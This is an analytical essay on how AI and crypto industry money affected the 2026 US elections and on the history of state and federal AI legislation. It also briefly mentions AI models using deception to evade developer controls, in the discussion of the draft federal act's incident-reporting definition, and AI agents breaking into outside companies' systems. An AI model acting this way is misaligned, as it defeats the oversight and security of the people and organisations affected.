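California nearly held a statewide vote on AI rules in 2026. OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, had each proposed a ballot measure on chatbots and children, and they merged the two measures on January 9. According to Common Sense Media (2026), the joint measure would have required companies to estimate users' ages, stop chatbots from fostering emotional dependency in children or simulating romance with them, and end advertising aimed at children.

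The sponsors needed 546,651 valid signatures. Critics worried mainly that the law would be hard to change. One told LAist that amending it would take a two-thirds vote of the legislature, which could prevent lawmakers from responding to new dangers. By February 12, OpenAI had dropped the measure. Fairplay (2026), a children's group that had opposed it with Encode AI, said industry should not write its own rules for protecting children.

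The legislature then passed a chatbot law itself, which Newsom signed in September. Adam's Law, named for a teenager who killed himself after using ChatGPT, addresses many of the same issues and also makes companies liable if they fail to take reasonable precautions, according to Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*. OpenAI lobbied on the bill and supported the final version. Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon also took part in the talks, and Anthropic negotiated an exemption because it does not allow users under 18.

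OpenAI might have used the ballot measure to bargain, since a company that can go to the voters has more leverage with legislators. But it dropped the measure seven months before the law passed. Its role in the negotiations seems to have mattered more, and it could have had that without a measure. *What we know about results in all 14 California ballot propositions* (Echelman, 2026) covers the statewide propositions in November, which ranged from voter ID to recall elections and did not include the chatbot measure.

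### The billionaire tax

More technology money went into the fight over California's Proposition 40 than into any other state contest of 2026. The measure would have imposed a one-time tax of 5% on the wealth of anyone worth more than $1 billion who was living in California on January 1, 2026. A healthcare workers' union, SEIU-UHW, proposed it to make up for federal cuts, and most of the revenue would have gone to healthcare. The union expected the tax to raise $100 billion, while the state's nonpartisan Legislative Analyst's Office estimated "tens of billions".

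Opponents of Proposition 40 put up $378.4 million, about 11 times the $33.5 million from supporters, according to Hong (2026), in *Silicon Valley's richest outspent supporters more than 10 to one*. The larger figure also covers the campaigns for two rival measures, Propositions 41 and 42, so it overstates what opponents spent against Proposition 40. Brin gave about $102 million, nearly a third of the $333 million that the main opposition committee, Building a Better California, had raised. He had spent nothing on California elections for more than 15 years before this one, according to Hase (2026), in *Silicon Valley Donors Poured $194M Into California Politics*.

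A gift of that size can make financial sense. A hypothetical resident worth $200 billion would have owed $10 billion. A $102 million gift is about 1% of that bill, so it is worth making if it raises the chance of defeating the tax by slightly more than one percentage point. Most AI rules do not threaten any single person with a loss this large. Testing and reporting duties cost a developer millions of dollars, not billions, though a law that let the government block a new model could cost far more.

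California voters rejected Proposition 40 by 52.8% to 47.2% (Hwang, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax. It worked*, 2026). They also passed Proposition 42, a constitutional amendment that bars new state taxes on personal property, including stocks, business stakes and intellectual property. The Associated Press called that result on November 13, when the measure led by 2.6 points with an estimated 96% of votes counted (Political Wire, *California Voters Pass Ban On Wealth Taxes*, 2026). The state has until December 11 to certify the count.

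Proposition 42 may have a longer effect than the defeat of the tax, because the union plans to try again in 2028 and would now face a constitutional barrier. Wallace (2026), in *Sergey Brin's $102 million helped sink California's billionaire tax*, explains that Propositions 41 and 42 were also a backup. If the tax had passed, either measure could have voided it by winning more votes. Supporters presented Proposition 42 as protection for pensions and retirement savings, although the billionaire tax would have applied to these only in accounts worth more than $10 million.

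The money may well have decided Proposition 42, because a switch by about 1.3% of voters would have reversed the result. Other factors also help explain the outcomes. Walters (2026) argues in *California's election featured a big showdown over taxes* that Californians have a long habit of rejecting taxes at the ballot box. Newsom endorsed Proposition 42 and opposed the tax in Proposition 40. The state teachers' association and Planned Parenthood's California affiliate also opposed the tax, though the state Democratic Party supported it. The same committee also campaigned for Proposition 41, which failed, so the committee's spending did not guarantee approval.

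The vote on Proposition 40, a tax measure, shows that technology billionaires will spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a state vote when their own fortunes are at stake, and that they can win when prominent Democrats take their side. The result is little evidence of whether voters want AI companies to test their models or pay for the harm they cause. It also does not show that the same money could defeat an AI safety measure, because opponents of such a measure could not warn voters about taxes on their savings.

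### Local votes on data centers

On the same day, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers, and the side favoring restrictions won all but one (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois had seven. Four Ohio cities, including Defiance and Sunbury, banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, and five others, including Piqua and Urbana, banned them outright. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) gives a slightly lower count. Tallies can differ because some votes were still being counted and because trackers choose what to include. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Redbud Consulting, 2026) includes zoning referendums and advisory questions, which have no legal force, alongside binding bans.

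Voters' reasons were mostly local. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) cites electricity costs and local control, and some voters also worried about water, noise and land. A question usually reaches the ballot where people have already organized against a project, so these 41 places were probably more hostile than the average American town, and the 98% result may not hold elsewhere. But a Bowling Green State University poll in October found that 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers, so the opposition is not limited to towns that held a vote.

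### Why the results differed

Nobody spent anything close to $378 million on the votes in towns like Piqua, and it would rarely have made sense to. A company that loses one local vote can often build in another town, but California's billionaires faced a single statewide vote on a tax they could not easily avoid, because it was to apply to anyone living in the state on January 1, ten months before the election.

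Voters also had more reason to see a data center as their own problem. People living nearby bear the noise and the demand on the power grid, while many of the benefits go to customers and shareholders elsewhere. A tax on about 200 billionaires costs most voters nothing directly, so its opponents had to persuade people of an indirect cost, such as the tax revenue lost if rich residents left. The Legislative Analyst's Office put that loss at less than $1 billion a year, but Newsom was giving the same warning, which probably made it more credible to Democrats than it would have been from Brin.

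Caution about change explains part of the tax result, because undecided voters can vote no to keep things as they are. It explains much less of the result in Ohio, where residents voted for new bans. It does not explain the vote on Proposition 42, unless voters took the amendment as a promise that nothing would happen to their savings.

Many voters had already made up their minds about data centers, but few people have firm views on model testing. A statewide vote on safety duties for AI developers might therefore be more like the tax vote. Both sides would have a chance to persuade voters, and in California neither would face a spending limit.

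## What the spending did to election results

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, 2026. By November 22 they had at least 258 of the 435 House seats, the largest majority since 1992, according to PBS News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026). Later race calls raised the number to at least 260. In the Senate, Republicans fell from 53 seats to 44, leaving 56 for the 54 Democrats and the two independents who side with them.

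Gioino (2026) reported in *'This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'* that Elon Musk's candidate lost the Senate race in Texas that night, and that the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson lost their own races. But Republicans with no billionaire behind them also did badly, so the wins and losses are weak evidence of what effect the money had.

### How much the AI groups spent

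*Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats. The figure comes from the writer Molly White's tracker, Tech Influence Watch. It is consistent with White's totals of about $250 million for crypto and AI groups combined and $170 million for crypto alone, which leave about $80 million for AI.

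Other published totals differ mainly in what they cover. WYSU (2026) reported in June that AI-focused super PACs had spent $43.3 million on congressional races, $23.5 million of it from Leading the Future. Sledge's total of $50.7 million covers only the two main networks and only the primaries. The Campaign Legal Center's figure of more than $180 million is larger because it counts donations to political groups, which may spend the money on other things or keep it.

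Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, and had just over $20 million left, Stan reported. From late October, its balance fell by nearly $14 million, but its general election spending rose by only about $2.6 million. Either it spent the rest on something else or the two balances cover different accounts.

### How the AI groups' candidates did

The table shows seven general election races in which AI groups spent money. The amounts include the groups' primary spending, and the vote shares are from November 4, before counting ended. The figures for the first four races come from Sataua, and most of the rest come from White (2026), *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*.

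| Race | Pro-AI spending | Safety-aligned spending | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | – | Annie Andrews (D), 51.1% to 46.7% |
| Nebraska, Senate | – | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts, 50.3% to 43.7% |
| Florida, 25th District | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz, 51.5% to 46.4% |
| Montana, 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | – | Sam Forstag (D), 51.5% to 45.7% |
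| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) | $612,000 against Buckhout | Don Davis (D), 50.1% to 46.8% |
| Colorado, 8th District | – | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R), $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D) | Rutinel |
| Alabama, 2nd District | – | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) | Shomari Figures (D) |

Leading the Future spent more on the South Carolina Senate race than on any other competitive general election race. The Republican, Darline Graham, had taken the seat in 2026 after Senator Lindsey Graham died. Her party should have held it easily, since Trump had carried the state by more than ten points and no Democrat had won a Senate election there since 1998. American Mission, the network's Republican arm, and Building the Future, a super PAC that supports data centers, both spent money to support her. Her Democratic opponent, Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline"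 and won by more than four points.

Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, calls this the only competitive race that Leading the Future entered. That depends on what counts as competitive, because the network also spent in Montana's 1st District, which was still too close to call the morning after the election, and in Florida's 25th, which Moskowitz won by about five points.

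Public First described the results as "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", according to Stan. The outcome in South Carolina supports that description, but Stan also reports that most Republicans backed by either side lost. In the Florida race, the candidate that Leading the Future supported beat the one that Public First supported.

### Separating AI money from crypto money

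White's article, published the morning after the election, covers twelve competitive races that news organizations had already called. In those races, crypto and AI super PACs together spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. She also gives amounts for each race, which makes it possible to separate the two industries' spending.

| Spender | On the losing side | On the winning side |
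|---|---|---|
| Crypto groups | $69 million | $13.9 million |
| Leading the Future and Building the Future | $4.6 million | $0 |
| Alliance for a Better Future | $2.1 million | $0 |
| Public First | $1.0 million | $0.9 million |
| Guardrails Alliance and Chris Larsen's super PAC | $0 | $1.6 million |

These sums are approximate. The losing column adds up to about $77 million, close to White's total. The winning column adds up to only about $16 million, compared with her $28.3 million, so her figure must include spending she doesn't list race by race, perhaps in primaries.

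AI groups supplied nearly $8 million of the money spent on losers and about $2.5 million of the money spent on winners. Most of the rest was crypto money, and $64 million went to the Ohio Senate race. Without Ohio, White's totals would be about $11 million on losers and $28 million on winners, so a claim that the technology industries mostly backed losers depends heavily on that race.

All of the pro-AI money on the list went to candidates who lost, while about 70% of the safety-aligned money went to candidates who won. This is probably because of the parties the groups helped. On this list, the pro-AI groups helped only Republicans, while the safety-aligned groups spent about two-thirds of their money helping Democrats. A Republican ran in each of the twelve races, and eleven of the twelve Republicans lost. The exception was Ricketts, whose opponent was an independent.

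### How to win 92% of your races

Both AI networks did very well in the primaries. Leading the Future had backed 28 candidates, of whom 25 had won and one had lost, according to a CNBC article republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Public First had won all 11 of its races except Alex Bores's. At about the same time, Fortune wrote that AI companies were "getting very little in return" across 35 elections. Both assessments are defensible because the networks won many inexpensive races, but the most expensive one went to a candidate neither had backed.

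Fairshake, the crypto network, provides the best data for judging such a record. A spokesman told the newsletter *Crypto In America* that the network had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, about 92%. White divided the races by how close they were expected to be, and counted wins in all 74 where Fairshake's candidate was a clear or likely favorite and in 10 of the 18 that were competitive.

Fairshake's candidates won 84 of those 92 races, but this record can't show whether its money had a large effect or none. Suppose that the 74 favorites it backed were certain to win and that the 18 competitive races were coin tosses. If the money had no influence, its candidates would be expected to win 74 + 9 = 83 races, or 90%. If the money raised a candidate's chance in each competitive race from 50% to 60%, which would be a very large effect, they would be expected to win 74 + 10.8 = 84.8 races, or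 92%. The difference is less than two wins, and the results of 18 coin tosses typically vary by about two wins in either direction.

The spending looks less successful when measured by dollars instead of races. About half of the $154.5 million that Fairshake spent went to help candidates who lost. In the primaries, crypto and AI groups together got the result they wanted in 80 of 88 seats (91%), but only 72% of their $133.8 million went to the winning side, according to White's *Election results*. The cheap races were easy to win, and the groups lost more often where they spent heavily.

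A high win rate can still help super PACs influence other politicians. White said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI* (2026) that AI super PACs mainly want to send a message to other candidates, since one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law.

The same caution applies to groups on the safety side. Tomorrow Together won all six races it entered (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #85*), but it spent against a Republican in each, in a year when Republicans lost more than 40 House seats. Public First has claimed 10 winners among 17 candidates, a much lower rate than after the primaries. Some Republicans it had helped to nominate, such as Marques and Singer, lost in November.

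### Why a defeat doesn't show that money failed

Whether a candidate won or lost doesn't show whether the AI groups' spending had an effect. The Democratic share of the national House vote rose by about nine points between 2024 and 2026. If the groups' advertising had gained Graham one point in South Carolina, she would still have lost.

The crypto industry spent about $40 million to beat Sherrod Brown in Ohio in 2024, when he lost, and $64 million in 2026, when he won. Comparing only these two elections is a misleading way to judge the effect of the money. The political climate better explains the results, since 2024 was a good year for Republicans and 2026 was a terrible one.

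Republican defeats in races without this money are more useful evidence. The party also lost Senate seats in Alaska, Mississippi and North Carolina, and none of those races is on White's list. So crypto and AI money can't be the reason Republicans lost so many seats, though "Data Center Darline" may have lost Graham some votes.

To measure the effect of money, a researcher needs to know how the same candidate would have done without it. Simply comparing spending with results overstates the effect when donors back likely winners and understates it when they back candidates in trouble.

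### What studies of persuasion have found

Experiments avoid this problem because chance decides which voters receive a campaign's message. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, who also ran the experiment on donors' access to congressional offices, combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018). In a typical experiment, a campaign contacts randomly chosen voters by phone, by mail or at the door, and researchers later compare their vote choices with those of the other voters.

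Kalla and Broockman's best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on whom people vote for in a general election was zero. They found two exceptions. A campaign could persuade voters when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign worked hard to identify the people who would care. Contact long before the election could also change opinions, but the effect had mostly worn off by election day.

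The review covers only persuasion, so a campaign could still gain votes by getting its supporters to the polls, which was the aim of much of Musk's field operation. Few of the experiments tested television, where super PACs spend much of their money. A television campaign reaches whole regions at once, which makes it hard to assign voters at random.

In *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (2022), John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw studied races from president to state treasurer between 2000 and 2018. They compared the vote in neighboring counties that belong to different television markets, the areas that receive the same local stations. Such counties can have similar voters, but one may see many more of a candidate's advertisements than the other. The researchers also looked at whether a county's vote shifted when one party's lead in advertising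 grew or shrank from one election to the next.

One study found that a lead in advertising wins votes for every kind of office, mainly by persuading people rather than by turning out supporters. The effect was small in presidential elections and much larger in races for lower offices, where voters know less about the candidates.

These results are compatible with Kalla and Broockman's, because an effect too small to show up in an experiment with a few thousand voters can still be visible across nearly two decades of elections. Sides and colleagues measured the effect of one side's advertising lead over the other, and a super PAC's ads may only cancel out the opponents' ads. A few million dollars from an AI group might not create much of a lead in an expensive Senate race. It could in a House race, and a 1-point effect matters in the few decided by less than a point.

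### Why money goes further in primaries

Voters cannot choose by party in a primary, so a single advertisement may be most of what they know about a candidate. Kalla and Broockman estimated that campaigns have zero persuasive effect in general elections, but noted that campaigns can persuade people in primaries and ballot measure contests.

Primaries are also cheaper to influence. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that American Mission spent about $372,000 to run one advertisement for Chris Gober across his Texas district before the March primary. That would be a small sum in a Senate race. Fewer people vote in primaries, so a candidate needs to persuade fewer voters.

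The Democratic primary in North Carolina's 4th District may be the best case that AI money changed a federal result. Representative Valerie Foushee, whom Public First had supported with $1.6 million, led by just over 1,000 votes after the first count, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). If about 500 of her voters had chosen her main opponent instead, the two would have been almost tied. It seems quite possible that the advertising won over that many people, at about $3,200 each. Axios thought the money had likely helped her, but she was also the incumbent, and we can't know how she would have done without it.

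Crypto groups' results follow the same pattern. In competitive primaries and runoffs, $30.8 million of their $48.5 million (64%) backed winners, by White's count. In the four competitive general election races that Fairshake entered, $13.5 million of about $72 million (19%) backed winners. Primaries are a slightly fairer test of the money's effect, since a national swing toward Democrats does not help one Democrat beat another. But donors choose whom to support in primaries too, so the 64% is not an estimate of that effect.

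Heavy spending fails fairly often in primaries. The crypto industry spent $10.3 million trying to stop Juliana Stratton from winning the Democratic nomination for the Senate in Illinois, but she won it and is now going to the Senate. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI and crypto industries "spent big and lost often" in the Illinois primaries. Stratton was already the state's lieutenant governor, so voters would have known her from more than the attacks.

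### How much AI moved votes

Money could also have mattered by making AI itself an issue. Very few voters named it as their main concern. In a New York Times/Siena poll in October 2026, less than 0.5% said that AI or data centers were the most important issue in deciding their vote, against 22% for the economy. The share was higher in battleground states but still below 1%. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3% called AI the most important problem facing the country, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Was this the AI election?*

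In another poll, cited by Hiscott and Hendrycks, 56% of respondents rated AI and data centers as a crucial or major influence on how they had voted for Congress. This result probably differs from the polls above because the question was different. Someone who has to name a single issue will say the economy, but the same person can call many issues "major" when asked about them one at a time. Larger shares rated government corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran as crucial or major influences.

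By a rough calculation, single-issue voters could have changed little. If 0.5% of voters decided on AI alone and four out of five of them chose the candidate who promised stricter rules, that candidate would gain 0.4 points and the opponent 0.1, a net gain of 0.3 points. With the 3% from the Reuters/Ipsos poll, the net gain would be 1.8 points, which is still less than the 3.3-point margin in North Carolina's 1st District, the closest race in the table of vote shares above. Voters who cared about AI among other issues could have added to this, but the polls don't show how many of them would have voted differently.

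Campaigns evidently thought AI and data centers were worth raising. The Democrats' House campaign committee posts messages online for outside groups to use in their advertising. In almost half of the key battleground races, those messages mentioned AI or data centers, often by attacking Republicans for supporting tax breaks for data center developers. Technology and AI ranked sixth among topics by Democratic ad spending, ahead of crime. Republicans raised the issue too, and a super PAC backed by Trump attacked Democrats over their ties to data centers.

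Hashim and colleagues conclude that AI played a small but meaningful part by adding to worries about corruption, jobs and electricity bills. That seems a fair reading of the polls. Brad Carson of Public First makes the stronger claim that a small number of intense voters can be decisive, as they have been on guns and abortion. That may prove true of AI, but supporters and opponents of gun control spent decades organizing their voters, and the AI groups have had about a year.

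## What the spending did to AI law

Donors who want light AI rules mainly want a national law that overrides state laws, and they had not gotten one by early December 2026. The leading bills in Congress would now let states keep stricter rules. But state safety bills did get weaker before becoming law, and AI companies had asked for some of the changes.

A link between a donor and a law is documented if records or participants show that the donor changed the result. It is plausible if the timing and motives fit but other explanations work about as well, and unsupported if it rests only on suspicion. Few claims about AI money are documented in this sense.

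### Do gifts change votes?

*Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder, 2003) reviewed about 40 studies of whether donations from political committees change votes in Congress. In about three of four cases, the donations had no statistically significant effect or were associated with fewer votes for the donor's side.

Donors prefer members who already agree with them, so Ansolabehere and colleagues compared each member's votes at times when donors gave more and times when they gave less. In this comparison, the link between gifts and votes almost disappeared. They concluded that members' votes depend mostly on their party, their voters and their own beliefs.

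Later work is less one-sided. The economist Thomas Stratmann combined the earlier studies statistically in a 2005 review and concluded that money does have some effect, since many weak results that point the same way can add up to a clear one. In 2002 he had published a more direct test, using House votes in 1991 and 1998 on repealing limits on banks' securities business. Members whose contributions from the financial industry changed between the two votes tended to change their votes too, and junior members responded more than senior ones.

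Looking only at votes may also miss the influence of donations, because much of a bill's content is settled before anyone votes on it. In *Buying Time* (1990), Richard Hall and Frank Wayman found that donations did little to explain House committee votes but helped explain which members put time and effort into a bill. Amy McKay's *Buying Amendments?* (2020) compared the wording that interest groups had requested for the Affordable Care Act with senators' amendments. Senators were more likely to offer a group's wording if its lobbyists had given them money.

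In *Quid Pro Quo?* (2020), Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch looked for favors of any kind by comparing companies whose preferred candidates narrowly won with companies whose candidates narrowly lost. If winners repaid their donors in ways that investors could foresee, the first group's share prices should have risen, but on average they did not.

All of this research is about capped gifts, so it is weak evidence about a super PAC that can spend millions against one person. Nobody can repeat Stratmann's test on AI yet either, because the only recorded vote specifically on blocking state AI laws seems to be the Senate's 99 to 1 vote, which has almost no variation to compare with donations.

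### California's veto and the weaker law that followed

SB 1047, Scott Wiener's 2024 AI safety bill, applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required safety plans, a way to shut a model down, and outside audits. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi.

Wiener weakened the bill in August 2024 by dropping a proposed state division that would have overseen the rules and limiting the attorney general's power to sue a developer before any harm occurred. He said the amendments responded to concerns from Anthropic and others in the industry, so Anthropic's influence on the text is documented. But the company got these changes by writing a letter, which did not require a political gift.

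Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost instead of by how people would use them. The industry's lobbying plausibly influenced him, because opponents had been making some of the same objections for months, but the claim that donors bought the veto is unsupported. Newsom could not run for governor again, though a politician with national ambitions still has reasons to stay on good terms with rich Californians.

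Newsom then convened a group of experts to advise on AI rules. In July 2025 Wiener rebuilt a smaller bill, SB 53, around the group's recommendations, according to his office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. The law requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. Wiener's July version would also have required them to hire outside auditors from 2030, but the final law does not.

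The veto also affected bills in other states. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that legislators had shifted from liability toward transparency, partly in response to the controversy over SB 1047. This may be the clearest case of AI companies' opposition changing the law. The change came through softer bills rather than changed votes, and before any AI super PAC existed.

The new super PACs did not stop California's SB 53. Leading the Future had announced itself a month before Newsom signed the law and had named California as one of its first four states. The industry used the law to argue for a federal one. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* reported that the Software & Information Industry Association said SB 53 meant Congress should now advance a single national framework.

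### The 99 to 1 vote

In May 2025 the House passed a budget package that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Republicans put the ban there because the Senate can pass a budget package with a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 votes. But the Byrd rule keeps provisions without a real budget purpose out of such packages. To get around it, the Senate Commerce Committee rewrote the ban as a condition for states to receive federal broadband money, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*.

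OpenAI had asked the White House that March for federal relief from state AI laws, and Andreessen Horowitz also supported overriding them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued publicly against the ten-year ban, as did 17 Republican governors and a bipartisan group of 40 state attorneys general. The state officials had reason to object with or without an AI company's support, because the ban would have reduced their power over their own laws.

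Ted Cruz, the ban's main sponsor in the Senate, needed the vote of Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to preserve laws protecting children and musicians. They agreed on a shorter ban with exemptions. Blackburn withdrew from the deal less than 24 hours after it became public, and the ban collapsed, as Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* recounts. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the package.

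The margin exaggerates the opposition to the ban. Cruz voted to remove it once he knew he had lost, and two days earlier one senator's support had seemed likely to decide the outcome. Sam Altman had given both Cruz and Blackburn the legal maximum the previous October, yet Cruz wrote the ban and Blackburn defeated it, which fits the research on capped gifts fairly well.

Large AI companies wanted the override, but there is no evidence that campaign money nearly won it, since the White House and House Republican leaders backed it anyway. The defeat may have prompted the spending, as Leading the Future launched about eight weeks after the vote.

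The White House then tried to put the ban into the annual defense bill and failed, according to Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who became one of the main writers of federal AI legislation (Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*). By this time the industry was spending much more on lobbying. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta spent $5.8 million, and Nvidia spent $1.9 million, up from $80,000 a year earlier. Anthropic spent $1.01 million and OpenAI spent $920,000, both company records. These amounts cover all the companies' lobbying in Washington, and Anthropic and Meta wanted different things, so the total does not show how much was spent on any one provision.

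The ban failed a second time after donors had given or promised Leading the Future about $100 million. The group had not yet run ads for or against any candidate in a federal election, so members of Congress had only its announcements to go on. The threat of future spending did not get them to accept the ban.

### The executive order against state laws

Trump signed an executive order on December 11, 2025, shortly after the defense bill attempt failed. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome. Trump also threatened in the order to withhold some broadband money from states on that list, and he called for a draft of a national law that would spare state rules on child safety.

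An executive order cannot cancel a state law, which only Congress or a court can do. The order could still discourage legislators, because defending a law in court is expensive and losing broadband money would hurt their states. California's SB 53 nevertheless took effect in January 2026 and remains in force.

The venture capitalist David Sacks pushed for the order as the White House's AI adviser, so a technology investor had a documented role in it. But the claim that the Brockmans' gift to Trump's super PAC produced the order is unsupported. They gave in the second half of 2025, and the administration had already supported a ban on state AI laws that summer. The order continued this policy after Congress had twice refused to pass a ban.

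### How New York's RAISE Act got weaker

The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to sign it, and in December she proposed replacing most of its text with language close to California's SB 53. Transformer ran the headline "Hochul guts the RAISE Act." She signed the act later that month after legislative leaders agreed to amend it in the new year. New York governors often make deals like this, so the law that takes effect may differ a good deal from the act the governor signed.

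| | California's SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act after the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of disaster | No | Yes | No |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |

The amendments also created an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers, so New York's final law is still somewhat stronger than California's. But they removed the original version's most important duty, under which a company could have broken the law by releasing a dangerous model. Companies now mainly have to publish their plans, follow them and report what goes wrong.

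Technology companies and investors had lobbied for a weaker law, and the amendments gave them much of what they wanted, so their influence is plausible, more so than in most of these cases. Hochul could also have had other reasons. Matching California's text makes compliance simpler, and Trump had just threatened states whose laws went further.

The role of election spending is harder to establish. Leading the Future announced its campaign against Alex Bores, the act's main Assembly sponsor, in November 2025, a month before Hochul signed the act. Its first advertisement did not appear until December and did not target Hochul. She was about to run for re-election and may have taken notice of the rich new super PAC, but there is no record that she did. Claims that the super PAC weakened the act are at best plausible.

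The Illinois legislature passed Senate Bill 315 in May 2026, although Leading the Future and Meta's committees had both picked the state as an early target. Trahan describes the resulting law as the first in the country to require annual independent safety audits of the leading AI developers. California, New York and Illinois now all have laws on the most capable models, so Ohio is the only one of Leading the Future's first four states without one.

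Newsom's veto therefore delayed outside audits more than it prevented them. SB 1047 would have required them in California from 2026. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), California unveiled proposals in November 2026 for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies. These resemble parts of SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed two years earlier. The delay was still valuable to AI companies because their models improved so much in those two years.

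### The FRONTIER Act and the shrinking override

Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a draft called the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. It combined federal duties for AI developers with a three-year override of state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft was the first serious attempt to offer the public something in return for the override. They probably timed it in response to Illinois, whose legislature had acted just before, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*.

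Readers disagreed about which state laws the draft would override. Lawyers at DLA Piper thought it could displace the frontier laws of all three states (DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026)), while Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that it would not. The lawyers' view is safer because they were reading the preemption clause itself. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, also read the clause as broad. He called the draft the best federal framework so far, but "net-negative as written" because of its effect on state law (Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*).

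The draft was stronger than the state laws in some ways and weaker in others. Its definition of a catastrophe, for example, did not require all the harm to come from a single incident. Companies would not have had to report a model that used deception to evade its developer's controls unless some other part of the definition applied, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

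Seven weeks later, on July 23, three members of Congress from each party, including Obernolte and Trahan, introduced the part on the most capable models as the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). The override was much narrower. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group, it covered new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, and generally left states free to regulate how people use AI.

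Alliance for a Better Future, which spent about $2 million on Republican Senate candidates, praised the act as "a serious step forward" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. The statement is better evidence of the group's views than its choice of candidates. The group was willing to accept federal duties for developers when they came with a limited override.

The change from one proposal to the next is easiest to see side by side.

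| Date | Proposal | Effect on state AI laws | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | House budget package | States could not enforce most of them for ten years | Senate removed the ban |
| June 2025 | Senate Commerce version | States had to comply with the ban to get certain broadband money | Senate removed the ban |
| Late 2025 | Addition to the defense bill | A similar ban | Left out of the bill |
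| June 2026 | Great American AI Act draft | Three-year override | Replaced by the FRONTIER Act |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Override of new state laws on audits, incident reports and disclosures | Not law |
| November–December 2026 | Revised FRONTIER Act, MONITOR Act, SAFE AI Act | Stronger state laws stay in force | Not law |

The override kept shrinking while the gifts and pledges behind it grew from almost nothing to more than $100 million. It might have shrunk faster without the money, but the most obvious cause is what AI systems did in 2026. Bullock dates the change in Washington to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities, and administration officials who had dismissed such risks began to take them seriously. Over the summer, reports emerged that AI agents had broken into outside companies' systems.

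### Why nothing passed in 2026

Industry money could also have influenced AI law by keeping bills from a vote. By mid-September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, including one with reporting and audit duties for developers of advanced AI, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, John Kennedy had a bill for an AI "kill switch", Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and Josh Hawley had a safety bill. Senators said none of these was moving (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

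Donors who oppose regulation would want delay, but Congress delays most things. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) reports that the Senate was on recess until September 14 and that members who were in Washington had other work to do. Trahan and Rep. Don Beyer also led a bipartisan group that pressed House leaders to act immediately (2026), seven weeks before an election in which super PACs could have punished them for it. Fear of the industry could plausibly have slowed the leaders down, but nobody has documented it.

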